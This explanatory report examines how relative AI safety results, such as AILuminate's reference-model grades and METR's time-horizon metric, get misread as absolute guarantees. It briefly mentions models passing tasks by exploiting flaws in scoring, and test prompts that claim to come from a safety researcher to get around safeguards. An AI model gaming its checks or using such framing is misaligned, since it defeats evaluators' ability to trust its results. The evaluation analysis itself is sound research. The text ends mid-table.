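# How relative AI safety metrics are misread as absolute guarantees

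## What makes a safety result relative

AI safety evaluations test AI models for behaviour or abilities that could cause harm. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these evaluations and publish the results in research papers, press releases and the documents that accompany a new model (model cards or system cards). One common test gives a model a fixed set of prompts and measures the violation rate, which is the share of prompts that produce a response that breaks the test's rules.

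Many safety results are relative, meaning they can be interpreted only against a stated reference point, as in "half as many violations as model X". Absolute risk is how often, or with what probability, a harm occurs in a stated population and period. Policymakers mostly want to know about absolute risk. An explainer written for them by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the core question in the debate is how safe a given model is. Evaluators cannot answer that directly. As CSET points out, nobody tests for biological risk by carrying out a biological attack, so evaluators measure intermediate factors, such as whether a model provides relevant information or shortens the planning of a hypothetical attack. Readers who want to know the absolute risk therefore often have only relative numbers.

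### Four kinds of result, and their baselines

Published results take four forms. A rate is a count divided by a number of trials, such as 2 violations in 1,000 prompts. A ratio of rates compares two rates, such as one fifth as many violations as the previous version. A rank or grade places a model in an order, such as third out of ten or "good". A threshold result records only whether a score fell above or below a preset cutoff.

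Anyone who knows several models' failure rates can calculate the ratios between them, rank the models and see which ones crossed a threshold, but nobody can recover the rates from those results. "One fifth as many" failures could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 0.005% to 0.001%, and a model can rank third out of ten whether all ten are dreadful or excellent.

Even a bare rate is relative, because it is a proportion of test prompts. Testers often write prompts to provoke failures, so a violation rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of customers' conversations go wrong. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models) and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. They advise testers to call such a number an "observed frequency" and to avoid the word "probability",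 which invites readers to apply the number outside the test.

The reference point of a comparison is its baseline. Developers compare a new model with a competitor's model or with their own previous version. The previous version is a baseline that changes with each release. If three releases in a row each halve the violation rate, the final rate is one eighth of the original, whether the original was high or low. A human baseline depends on whether the testers hired novices or specialists and how hard those people tried. In an uplift study, the baseline is a control group that attempts the same task without the model. Some developers compare their safeguards with other developers' safeguards, or consider only their system's marginal risk, which is what it adds to the risk that already exists without it. The last common baseline is a threshold in the developer's own safety framework, which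 is set by the same company whose model is being tested.

### Relative risk, absolute risk and exposure

Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades and has settled definitions. Here, p₀ is the risk in the comparison group and p₁ is the risk in the treated group. For an AI model, these could be the failure rates of the old and new versions.

- Relative risk = p₁ / p₀
- Relative risk reduction = 1 − p₁ / p₀
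- Absolute risk reduction = p₀ − p₁
- Number needed to treat = 1 / (p₀ − p₁), the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one event

*Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026) compares the relative and absolute risk reductions in a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide. Over a median of 15.9 months, 3.8% of patients on the drug had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, against 4.8% on placebo. The risk on the drug was about 21% lower in relative terms and one percentage point lower in absolute terms, so doctors would have to treat about 100 patients for that period to prevent an event in one of them.

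A constant ratio can also hide large differences between groups of patients. Statins cut the risk of vascular events by about 20% in people at high and low risk alike. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, calculate that over ten years this lowers a 1% risk by 0.2 percentage points and a 20% risk by 4 points. The numbers needed to treat to prevent one event are therefore 500 and 25. CONSORT, the reporting guideline for clinical trials, recommends giving relative and absolute measures together, according to the tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*.

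For a product in mass use, exposure also matters. Exposure is the number of uses, users or attempts to which a rate applies, and the expected number of events is the rate times the exposure. If one model improves from 10 harmful outputs per thousand uses to 2, and another from 10 per million to 2, both developers can truthfully announce "80% fewer harmful outputs".

| | First model | Second model |
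|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs, before and after | 10 to 2 per thousand | 10 to 2 per million |
| Relative reduction | 80% | 80% |
| Absolute reduction | 8 per thousand | 8 per million |
| Uses for each harmful output avoided | 125 | 125,000 |
| Harmful outputs left in a billion uses | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |

The ratio is identical, and it tends to sound larger than the absolute difference. A billion uses is also a realistic figure. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so a billion messages took less than ten hours. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported.

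A failure rate on prompts about self-harm applies to the messages people send about self-harm, not to all messages. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain the same kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate and toxicity. These requests made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of a large collection of real chats, respectively. Multiplying gives roughly 11 and 69 unrefused requests per million conversations, a sixfold difference, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

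The same failure rate can also imply very different amounts of potential harm at two companies. In an illustration by Yu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of test scenarios about teenagers who had injured themselves in a suicide attempt. Because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, they estimated about 46,200 such conversations a month for OpenAI's model and 2,300 for Anthropic's. Their index of potential harm, which also weighs severity and how far the responses fell short, was about 14 times higher for OpenAI, a difference that the equal failure rates don't show. The usage figures are assumptions and proxies, and the index does not count injured people.

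ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write product standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and includes exposure in the probability. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity.

### What drops out on the way to the buyer

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model with 1,000 prompts each and logs 10 violations for the old version and 2 for the new. Every prompt was in English, none had a follow-up question, and the testers used the programming interface (API) rather than the consumer app. The developer prints both rates in the system card with a paragraph on method, but announces "80% fewer harmful responses". A headline writer shortens this to "much safer", and a school district comparing suppliers later treats the product as the safe one, though everyone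 involved may have acted in good faith.

The baseline is easy to lose because headline writers cut the phrase "than our previous version." Readers who don't see the comparison can't ask how bad the previous version was.

The conditions of a safety test rarely match those in which people use the product. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that tests which rely on API access and focus on accuracy miss much of what a deployed product does, including how consistently it answers, which sources it draws on, and whether its safety mechanisms work. Conversation length also differs. In 68% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, the model answers isolated single messages, whereas people usually send a chatbot several messages in one conversation.

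Evaluators often don't record uncertainty at all. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission would matter in the invented example, where the counts are 10 and 2. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data to show how far sampling error could move an estimate. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the interval for the reduction runs from about 9% to about 96%. The semaglutide trial's estimate was also imprecise. Its hazard ratio, which is similar to relative risk but accounts for when events happen, was 0.79 with an interval from 0.57 to 1.11, so the data did not rule out that the drug had no effect.

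A safety result is relative to the test's scope, meaning what the test covered. About 81% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed look only for risks defined in advance, and just 34% document their blind spots. On benchmarks limited to predefined risks, "fewer harmful responses" means fewer responses of the kinds on the testers' list. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, proposes keeping a separate record of who ran an evaluation, what access they had and which materials outsiders can inspect. It argues that combining all of this into one safety score hides the reason for the score.

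### Does the test measure what its name says?

A result can mislead even when it is reported with its baseline, conditions, uncertainty and scope, if a test with "safety" in its name measures something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which, like safety, no one can observe directly. Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with at least some evidence of construct validity. They single out alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", as often having contested definitions.

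In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine an absurd test that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and a tester could apply it perfectly, but the score would have nothing to do with safety.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines AI agents that operate a phone, where the risky moments involve permissions, messages or transactions. An agent that cannot find the right button at such a moment does no damage, so a test that counts only damaging actions will score it as if it had judged well. A later version that can find the button could then score as less safe even if its judgement is no worse. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* presents its benchmark as a diagnostic tool and warns against reading the scores as proof that a product is ready for release.

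Another weakness is the chain of proxies between a score and actual harm. Testers write prompts to represent an abstract idea such as toxicity, then score the model's answers, often using another model as the judge. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Users' exposure to harm may not have halved, because nobody has established how the score relates to the harm people experience.

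Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two rates is meaningful only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate validly measures its own quantity. They explain this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The claim that the survival rate was higher on the new treatment describes those patients and can't be disputed. The claim that future patients would also do better is an inference, which needs statistics. The claim that the new treatment is superior is an evaluation, which depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure of superiority when it leaves out side effects and cost. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, no sample size could have made the comparison valid. Chouldechova and colleagues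 find that mismatches of this sort are common in published attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed.

### The case for relative metrics

Relative metrics are still worth using, because they are often the only thing anyone can measure. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks, or decided against them, in research, product development or policy. One policy researcher told them that relative comparisons are doable, while an absolute assessment of a model's risk is "a lot harder", because a benchmark differs from the way people will use the model. But the same researcher also said that benchmarks meant to inform policy require an understanding of "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities".

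Some decisions call for a relative result. A company that has already decided to buy one of two models needs to know which fails less often on work like its own. A developer who wants to know whether a recent change made a model worse needs the previous version as a baseline, and several people Hardy and colleagues interviewed used benchmarks this way. A poor score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get it released. ISO/IEC also accepts comparison with similar products as one way to evaluate a risk.

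Relative results can also hold up better in new settings than absolute ones. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into categories. When researchers built a new test set by the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, conclude from this and similar studies that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more firmly than claims about how often a model will err. In medicine, Zaitoon and colleagues similarly note that relative effects generally carry over to new populations better than absolute ones, and that the best estimate for an individual patient comes from applying the relative effect to that patient's starting risk.

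It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to AI safety. The ImageNet studies tested every model on the same pictures and scored them by the same rule. Studies that report attack success rates often differ in their test inputs or scoring rules, and when they do, a ranking across studies is no more reliable than the rates themselves. The medical method also needs a starting risk to apply the ratio to, and for many harms from AI nobody has measured one.

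### When a misreading counts as documented

People misunderstood the word "safe" before AI existed. The ISO/IEC guide says the public often takes it to mean protection from all hazards, and it advises against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives because they are "likely to be misinterpreted as an assurance of freedom from risk". For example, it prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What is tolerable depends on the current values of society, so it cannot be determined from a test score alone.

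To say that a particular person has misread a particular result is a stronger claim and needs a rule. That rule can be based on the account of validity that Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt, in which validity is a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and broader conclusions require evidence for more assumptions. The same score can therefore be sound support for "version B broke the rules less often than version A on these prompts" but no support for "version B is safe for children".

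A misreading is documented when an identifiable person or organisation has drawn an absolute conclusion that the result does not support, for example in a headline, a speech, a law, a contract or the developer's own announcement. If the wording could easily lead readers to such a conclusion but no one is on record as having drawn it, the misreading is possible but not documented. Repeating "80% fewer than the previous version" is not a misreading, and neither is choosing the model with the lower rate. Someone who calls a product safe because of other evidence has not misread the test either.

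Readers do not always mistake relative scores for absolute ones. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who all used benchmarks to compare models. Few treated the scores as an absolute signal, and those in product and policy work usually wanted further evidence before making a serious decision. This was a small group of specialists, and journalists, ministers and procurement officers may read the same numbers differently, but that would need evidence in each case.

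## AILuminate: safety grades set against a reference model

The AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots by how often they give hazardous answers. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, launched version 1.0 in December 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit. Each system receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, and four of the five depend on how other models performed. MLCommons offers the benchmark to purchasers and policymakers as well as developers, so many of the intended readers are not specialists.

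### From 12,000 prompts to one word

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the method. The test covers 12 hazard categories:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
- **Contextual**, meaning hazardous only in some settings: sexual content and specialised advice

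MLCommons hired three suppliers to write 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half of them. The other 12,000, with 1,000 in each category, form the official test, and MLCommons keeps them hidden so nobody can train a model on them. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. No prompt imitates an expert attacker, who Ghosh and colleagues say would get a much higher share of unsafe answers.

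The system answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. A group of language models then judges whether the answer breaks the rules. MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise build the same group of models into a product and filter out the answers they would flag. The violation rate, S, is the percentage of answers that the group marks as violations.

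To turn S into a grade, MLCommons needs a reference rate. It considers only "accessible" models, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, so that anyone can download and run them. It takes the two that perform best and uses the higher of their violation rates, so the reference is in effect the second-best small open model. A system's violation rate divided by the reference rate is called S*.

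| Grade | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S ≤ 0.1% | At most 12 violations in 12,000 answers |
| Very Good | S* ≤ 0.5 | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 < S* < 1.5 | Similar to the reference |
| Fair | 1.5 ≤ S* < 3 | At least one and a half times the reference rate |
| Poor | S* ≥ 3 | At least three times the reference rate |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports version 1.0 results in English for 15 systems. None received a grade of Excellent. Four were graded Very Good, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b, and eight were graded Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two Mistral models were graded Fair, and OLMo, an older model that MLCommons included as a control, was graded Poor.

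Only the Excellent grade has a fixed cut-off, and whether a model meets it still depends on how hard the prompts are. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a companion test of how well models withstand attempts to get around their safeguards. Before any such attempt, eight open models broke the rules in 11.08% of their answers. But the testers used only prompts that at least two of 12 systems had already failed, so the figure would have been lower on an unfiltered set.

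### One system, four grades

Suppose a system breaks the rules in 0.8% of its answers, or 96 times in 12,000. Its grade depends on the reference:

| Reference rate | Ratio (S*) | Grade of the 0.8% system |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2 | Very Good |
| 1% | 0.8 | Good |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | Fair |
| 0.25% | 3.2 | Poor |

The system gives the same 96 bad answers in every row.

The scale also guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better, as Ghosh and colleagues intended. The reference model is Good by definition, because its ratio to itself is 1, and the other model in the pair did at least as well. But the guarantee would hold even if 30% of the reference model's answers broke the rules, in which case Good would cover every rate between 15% and 45%. If the reference rate fell to 0.2%, no system could earn Very Good, because any system with half that rate would already be Excellent.

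Grades can also differ between languages. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates Gemma 2 9b as Good, one grade lower than in English. It rates Mistral Large with an output filter as Very Good, compared with Good in English. Readers cannot tell from the grades alone whether Gemma gave worse answers in French or the reference model gave better ones.

### The case for grading on a ratio

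The best argument for a relative scale is that the automated judge makes mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues think these mistakes are the largest source of error in the scores. They tuned the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it flags many harmless answers. They argue that because the same judge scores the reference model, the bias affects both models' violation rates and distorts the ratio much less than it distorts either rate alone.

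How well the comparison with a reference corrects for a judge's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. If the judge doubles every system's violation count, the ratio stays the same. If it wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless answers, the ratio moves towards 1. For example, a system with a true violation rate of 0.2%, compared with a reference at 1%, has a true ratio of 0.2 and should be graded Very Good. A judge that also flags 1% of harmless answers would record rates of about 1.2% and 2%, for a ratio of 0.6, and the system would drop to Good. This error affects the fixed cut-off for Excellent even more, since a system with no violations would be recorded at 1% and miss the grade.

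Maple and colleagues checked the judge against human labels in the companion test, where answers are harder to assess. It missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers. They conclude that the violation rates are not precise but that the judge is stable enough for relative grading, though they warn that its errors may differ from system to system. The 37.9% rate cannot apply to the whole test, because the judge would then have flagged more than a third of all answers, and it flagged only 18.65% even when the prompts were attacked. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most.

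AILuminate 1.0 reports each result as a single headline grade, although Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty around that result can span several grades.

### What happens to old grades

Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference model to improve over time, which would raise the standard for every other system. A chatbot that stayed the same could then fall from Very Good to Good at its next test. Its old grade would not change because, according to MLCommons' FAQ page *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, every official score belongs to one release of the benchmark. Once MLCommons retires a release, anyone who publishes a result from it must state prominently that the result is "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making".

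Finding out which release is current takes some effort. MLCommons' main benchmark page describes version 1.0 and the question page describes 1.1, while Maple and colleagues used version 1.4 for their October 2026 paper. The 15 systems with English grades under version 1.0 date from 2024, and buyers have since moved to newer models. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the organization has tested 109 models across its safety and security benchmarks.

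The pool of candidate reference models can also change. In the companion test, "accessible" models may have up to 31 billion parameters, about twice the earlier limit. The testers planned to include ten systems but lost two when a hosting company changed its catalogue. That left three accessible models, and the second best of them was the reference for every system. With so few candidates, losing one small model can change which comes second, and therefore change the grades of unrelated systems.

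Attacks lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version of the companion test, and by 7.57 points in the new version. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller drop as evidence that models became safer, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed.

### What MLCommons lets vendors say

MLCommons wanted a grade that people without technical training could act on. Ghosh and colleagues list questions the grade should help them answer, such as "Should I release this system?" and "Should I buy this system?" According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, said at the launch that the aim was to turn the results into "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with".

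Grading against a reference model makes the results easier to use. A purchasing officer has no way to know whether a violation rate of 0.8% on hidden prompts is high, but can compare a product with a model that anyone can download. If a paid product earns only a Fair, the buyer learns that a small open model broke the rules less often. But the ratio includes no information about who will use the system or what harm the buyer can accept, and the decision to buy it at all depends on both.

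MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that advertises its grade to name the exact system, the language, the benchmark and its version, and the date it retrieved the result. The company may compare the grade only with grades from the same version and language, and it may not publish practice results. The advertised system must also have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested, because changing these can change the grade. Mistral Large, for example, was graded Fair without an output filter and Good with one.

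These rules prevent several kinds of misuse, but they don't require the company to mention the reference model. In MLCommons' own sample announcement, an invented product, SmartAI Chat Model 3.2, "achieved a top-level grade of 'Very Good'" on version 1.0 in US English. The sentence omits the reference model, the violation rate and the fact that the scale is relative. A company could follow the rules and still leave readers thinking that an independent body had found its product very safe.

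### How others repeated the grades

Much of the launch coverage reused MLCommons' announcement. AIwire (2024) repeated the announcement's description of the benchmark as a "scientific, independent analysis of LLM risk" that companies could immediately use in their decisions. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) and KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate, an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* used the same wording. Mattson said AI models need standard tests, as cars and planes do, and hoped the benchmark would give companies "better clarity about the safety of the systems they use".

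A reader could take this passage to mean that the grades measure risk directly, but it does not call any product safe, so it is not a documented case of that misreading. AIwire's longer article on the launch says plainly that the grading is relative, not an absolute measure of safety, because it is based on a comparison with accessible models.

The benchmark has since reached policymakers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists it in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, under the entry *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, has a section on it.

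The clearest misreading comes from MLCommons itself. One answer on its question page says that Good corresponds to a "competitive" level of safety, which fairly describes a ratio near 1. The next answer says that Good corresponds to "the minimum acceptable level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot, but the test can show only that a system breaks the rules about as often as the second-best small open model. The misreading is mild, because MLCommons qualifies that answer with "given the present state of the art" and says elsewhere on the page that a good grade does not mean a system is risk free and that buyers should not rely on the benchmark alone.

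### How typical is AILuminate?

Like most of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, AILuminate relies mainly on a pass-or-fail proportion, and it does not weigh severity. An answer that gives tax advice without a disclaimer counts as one violation, and so does an answer that helps someone make nerve gas. All 12 categories have equal numbers of prompts, so a system with 96 missing disclaimers gets the same overall grade as one with 96 answers about weapons. The separate grades for each hazard would reveal the difference. Ghosh and colleagues mention a graded scale as a possible improvement.

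Yu and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that rate severity, but only 14 had levels based on cited research, industry standards or usage policies. In the others, the levels came from the researchers' own judgement or labels generated by a language model, or had no stated basis.

To allow for how often people make each kind of request, Yu and colleagues convert refusal rates into estimated exposure:

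estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real conversations with such requests

They take refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark with categories drawn from government regulations and company policies, and the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. In the paper's main table, they apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku in four categories, and two of the rows are wrong.

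For violence and extremism, the table prints a refusal rate of 80.6%, a share of 0.79% and an exposure of 0.0115. The formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015. For sexual content, it prints a refusal rate of 84.8%, a share of 5.93% and an exposure of 0.0012, where the formula gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.0090. The paper's appendix shows what happened. There, the refusal rate is 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence and extremism, so the main table has swapped the refusal rates and the results but not the shares. With the appendix's figures, the formula works:

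| Category | Refusal rate | Share of conversations | Unrefused requests per million conversations | Printed in the main table, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 | 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 | 1,200 |

The paper's text repeats the error and names violence and extremism as the category with the high exposure, giving a figure nearly ten times the correct one. The general point still holds after the correction. Claude 3 Haiku's rate of failing to refuse was about nine times as high for sexual requests as for self-harm requests, but the estimated exposure was about a thousand times as high, mostly because people make sexual requests far more often.

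Yu and colleagues write that the conversion preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same share, but not necessarily when categories are added together. In their appendix, Claude 3 Opus refuses 84.4% of all AIR 2024 prompts and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, refuses 70.9%. But across the four categories combined, Opus has about 20,000 unrefused requests per million conversations and Llama has 13,700. The order reverses because Llama refuses more sexual requests, which dominate the total. The overall refusal rates also cover categories outside these four.

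The total doesn't show that Llama is the safer model. Like the original rates, it ignores severity, counting an explicit story and help with a terrorist attack as one request each. It also counts ambiguous answers as failures, since AIR 2024 records a refusal only when the model clearly declines. People who use Claude or Llama may also ask for different things than the ChatGPT users in WildChat. Yu and colleagues offer the figures as a demonstration, not as precise estimates of risk.

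Yu and colleagues also extend the method from exposure to financial cost, using copyright as the example. In one benchmark, attempts to make GPT-4 Turbo reproduce protected material succeeded 0.6% of the time. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten messages, and assume that about 1% of messages are such attempts, about 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit or payment, and a typical award is about $31,600. The expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year, or a thousand times that with a million daily users. The 1% is the weakest number because it includes all attempts to get around safeguards, not only those involving copyright.

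A buyer who knows a chatbot's violation rate for each hazard, and roughly what its users will ask, could make a similar estimate. An AILuminate grade cannot replace those rates, because a system graded Very Good may break the rules in 0.2% of its answers or in 2%, depending on the reference model.

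## METR's time horizon: task length measured against human workers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates, and the chart is often cited in debates about AI progress.

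METR prioritizes evaluations that help people assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, but a time horizon measures ability, not harm. Someone who misreads it is more likely to overestimate what AI can do than to feel too safe, as a buyer might after misreading an AILuminate grade.

### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. Most people find an hour of work easier to interpret than a score of 60% on a coding test.

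METR uses a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less affected by very slow attempts than the ordinary mean. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

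METR then runs the model on each task, typically six to eight times, and checks for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. They are zero when the two chances are equal, which happens when t equals h.

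METR first put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the log-odds fall by 1 each time the task length doubles:

| Task length for a person | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 145 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 289 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 578 minutes | −1 | 27% |

An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.386. The task must therefore be 1.386 halvings shorter than 289 minutes, which is about 111 minutes (289 ÷ 2^1.386). The same model's horizon is nearly five hours or less than two, depending on the success rate required.

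Real curves can be much flatter than this one. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, the next version, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

A 50% horizon also describes an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

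### Which people and which tasks

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended highly ranked universities, but they start each task without prior context. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, and so would the best engineers at AI companies.

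Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the sample of people is very small and biased. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, under timed conditions. METR estimated the human completion times for the other 26.

METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, although a failed three-hour attempt suggests that the task takes longer than three hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that accounting for failures would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excludes failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

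The choice of tasks matters at least as much. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Neither model had changed, and METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 289-minute horizon on software would have a horizon of only three to seven minutes on these screen-based tasks.

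*Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, discusses the best models at a time when their time horizon on software tasks was roughly an hour. On a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, those models succeeded only a little over 40% of the time.

Even within software, the same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

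### Kwa's corrections

Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, responded to the misinterpretations in a note that METR published in January 2026. He still believed in the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

A time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a model with a five-hour horizon may never have worked for five hours.

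Kwa also pointed out that the estimates are imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is about 11 times the lower. Kwa had no idea whether the true value was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks, but Kwa saw little reason to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

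The note also warns against assuming that people can safely delegate any task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. On the illustrative curve above, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours would reach that success rate only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less.

Even the 20-minute figure would be a guess, because METR's data can't establish horizons at very high success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than METR has in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

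A company can't calculate labour savings directly from a time horizon either. If a model needs help half as often, each failure may be more complicated and take longer to fix. Kwa writes that to calculate the savings, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

It is also unclear what a horizon of months or years would mean. A person on a three-year project works with colleagues and gets feedback from a manager. None of METR's tasks at the time involved back-and-forth with a human, so a "three-year horizon" could mean doing the project with normal supervision or with none.

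### How far a single estimate can move

In March 2026, after a mistake was found in the curve fitting, METR analyzed how much its results depended on its own choices. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was the longest at the time and therefore the most sensitive to those choices.

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
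|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
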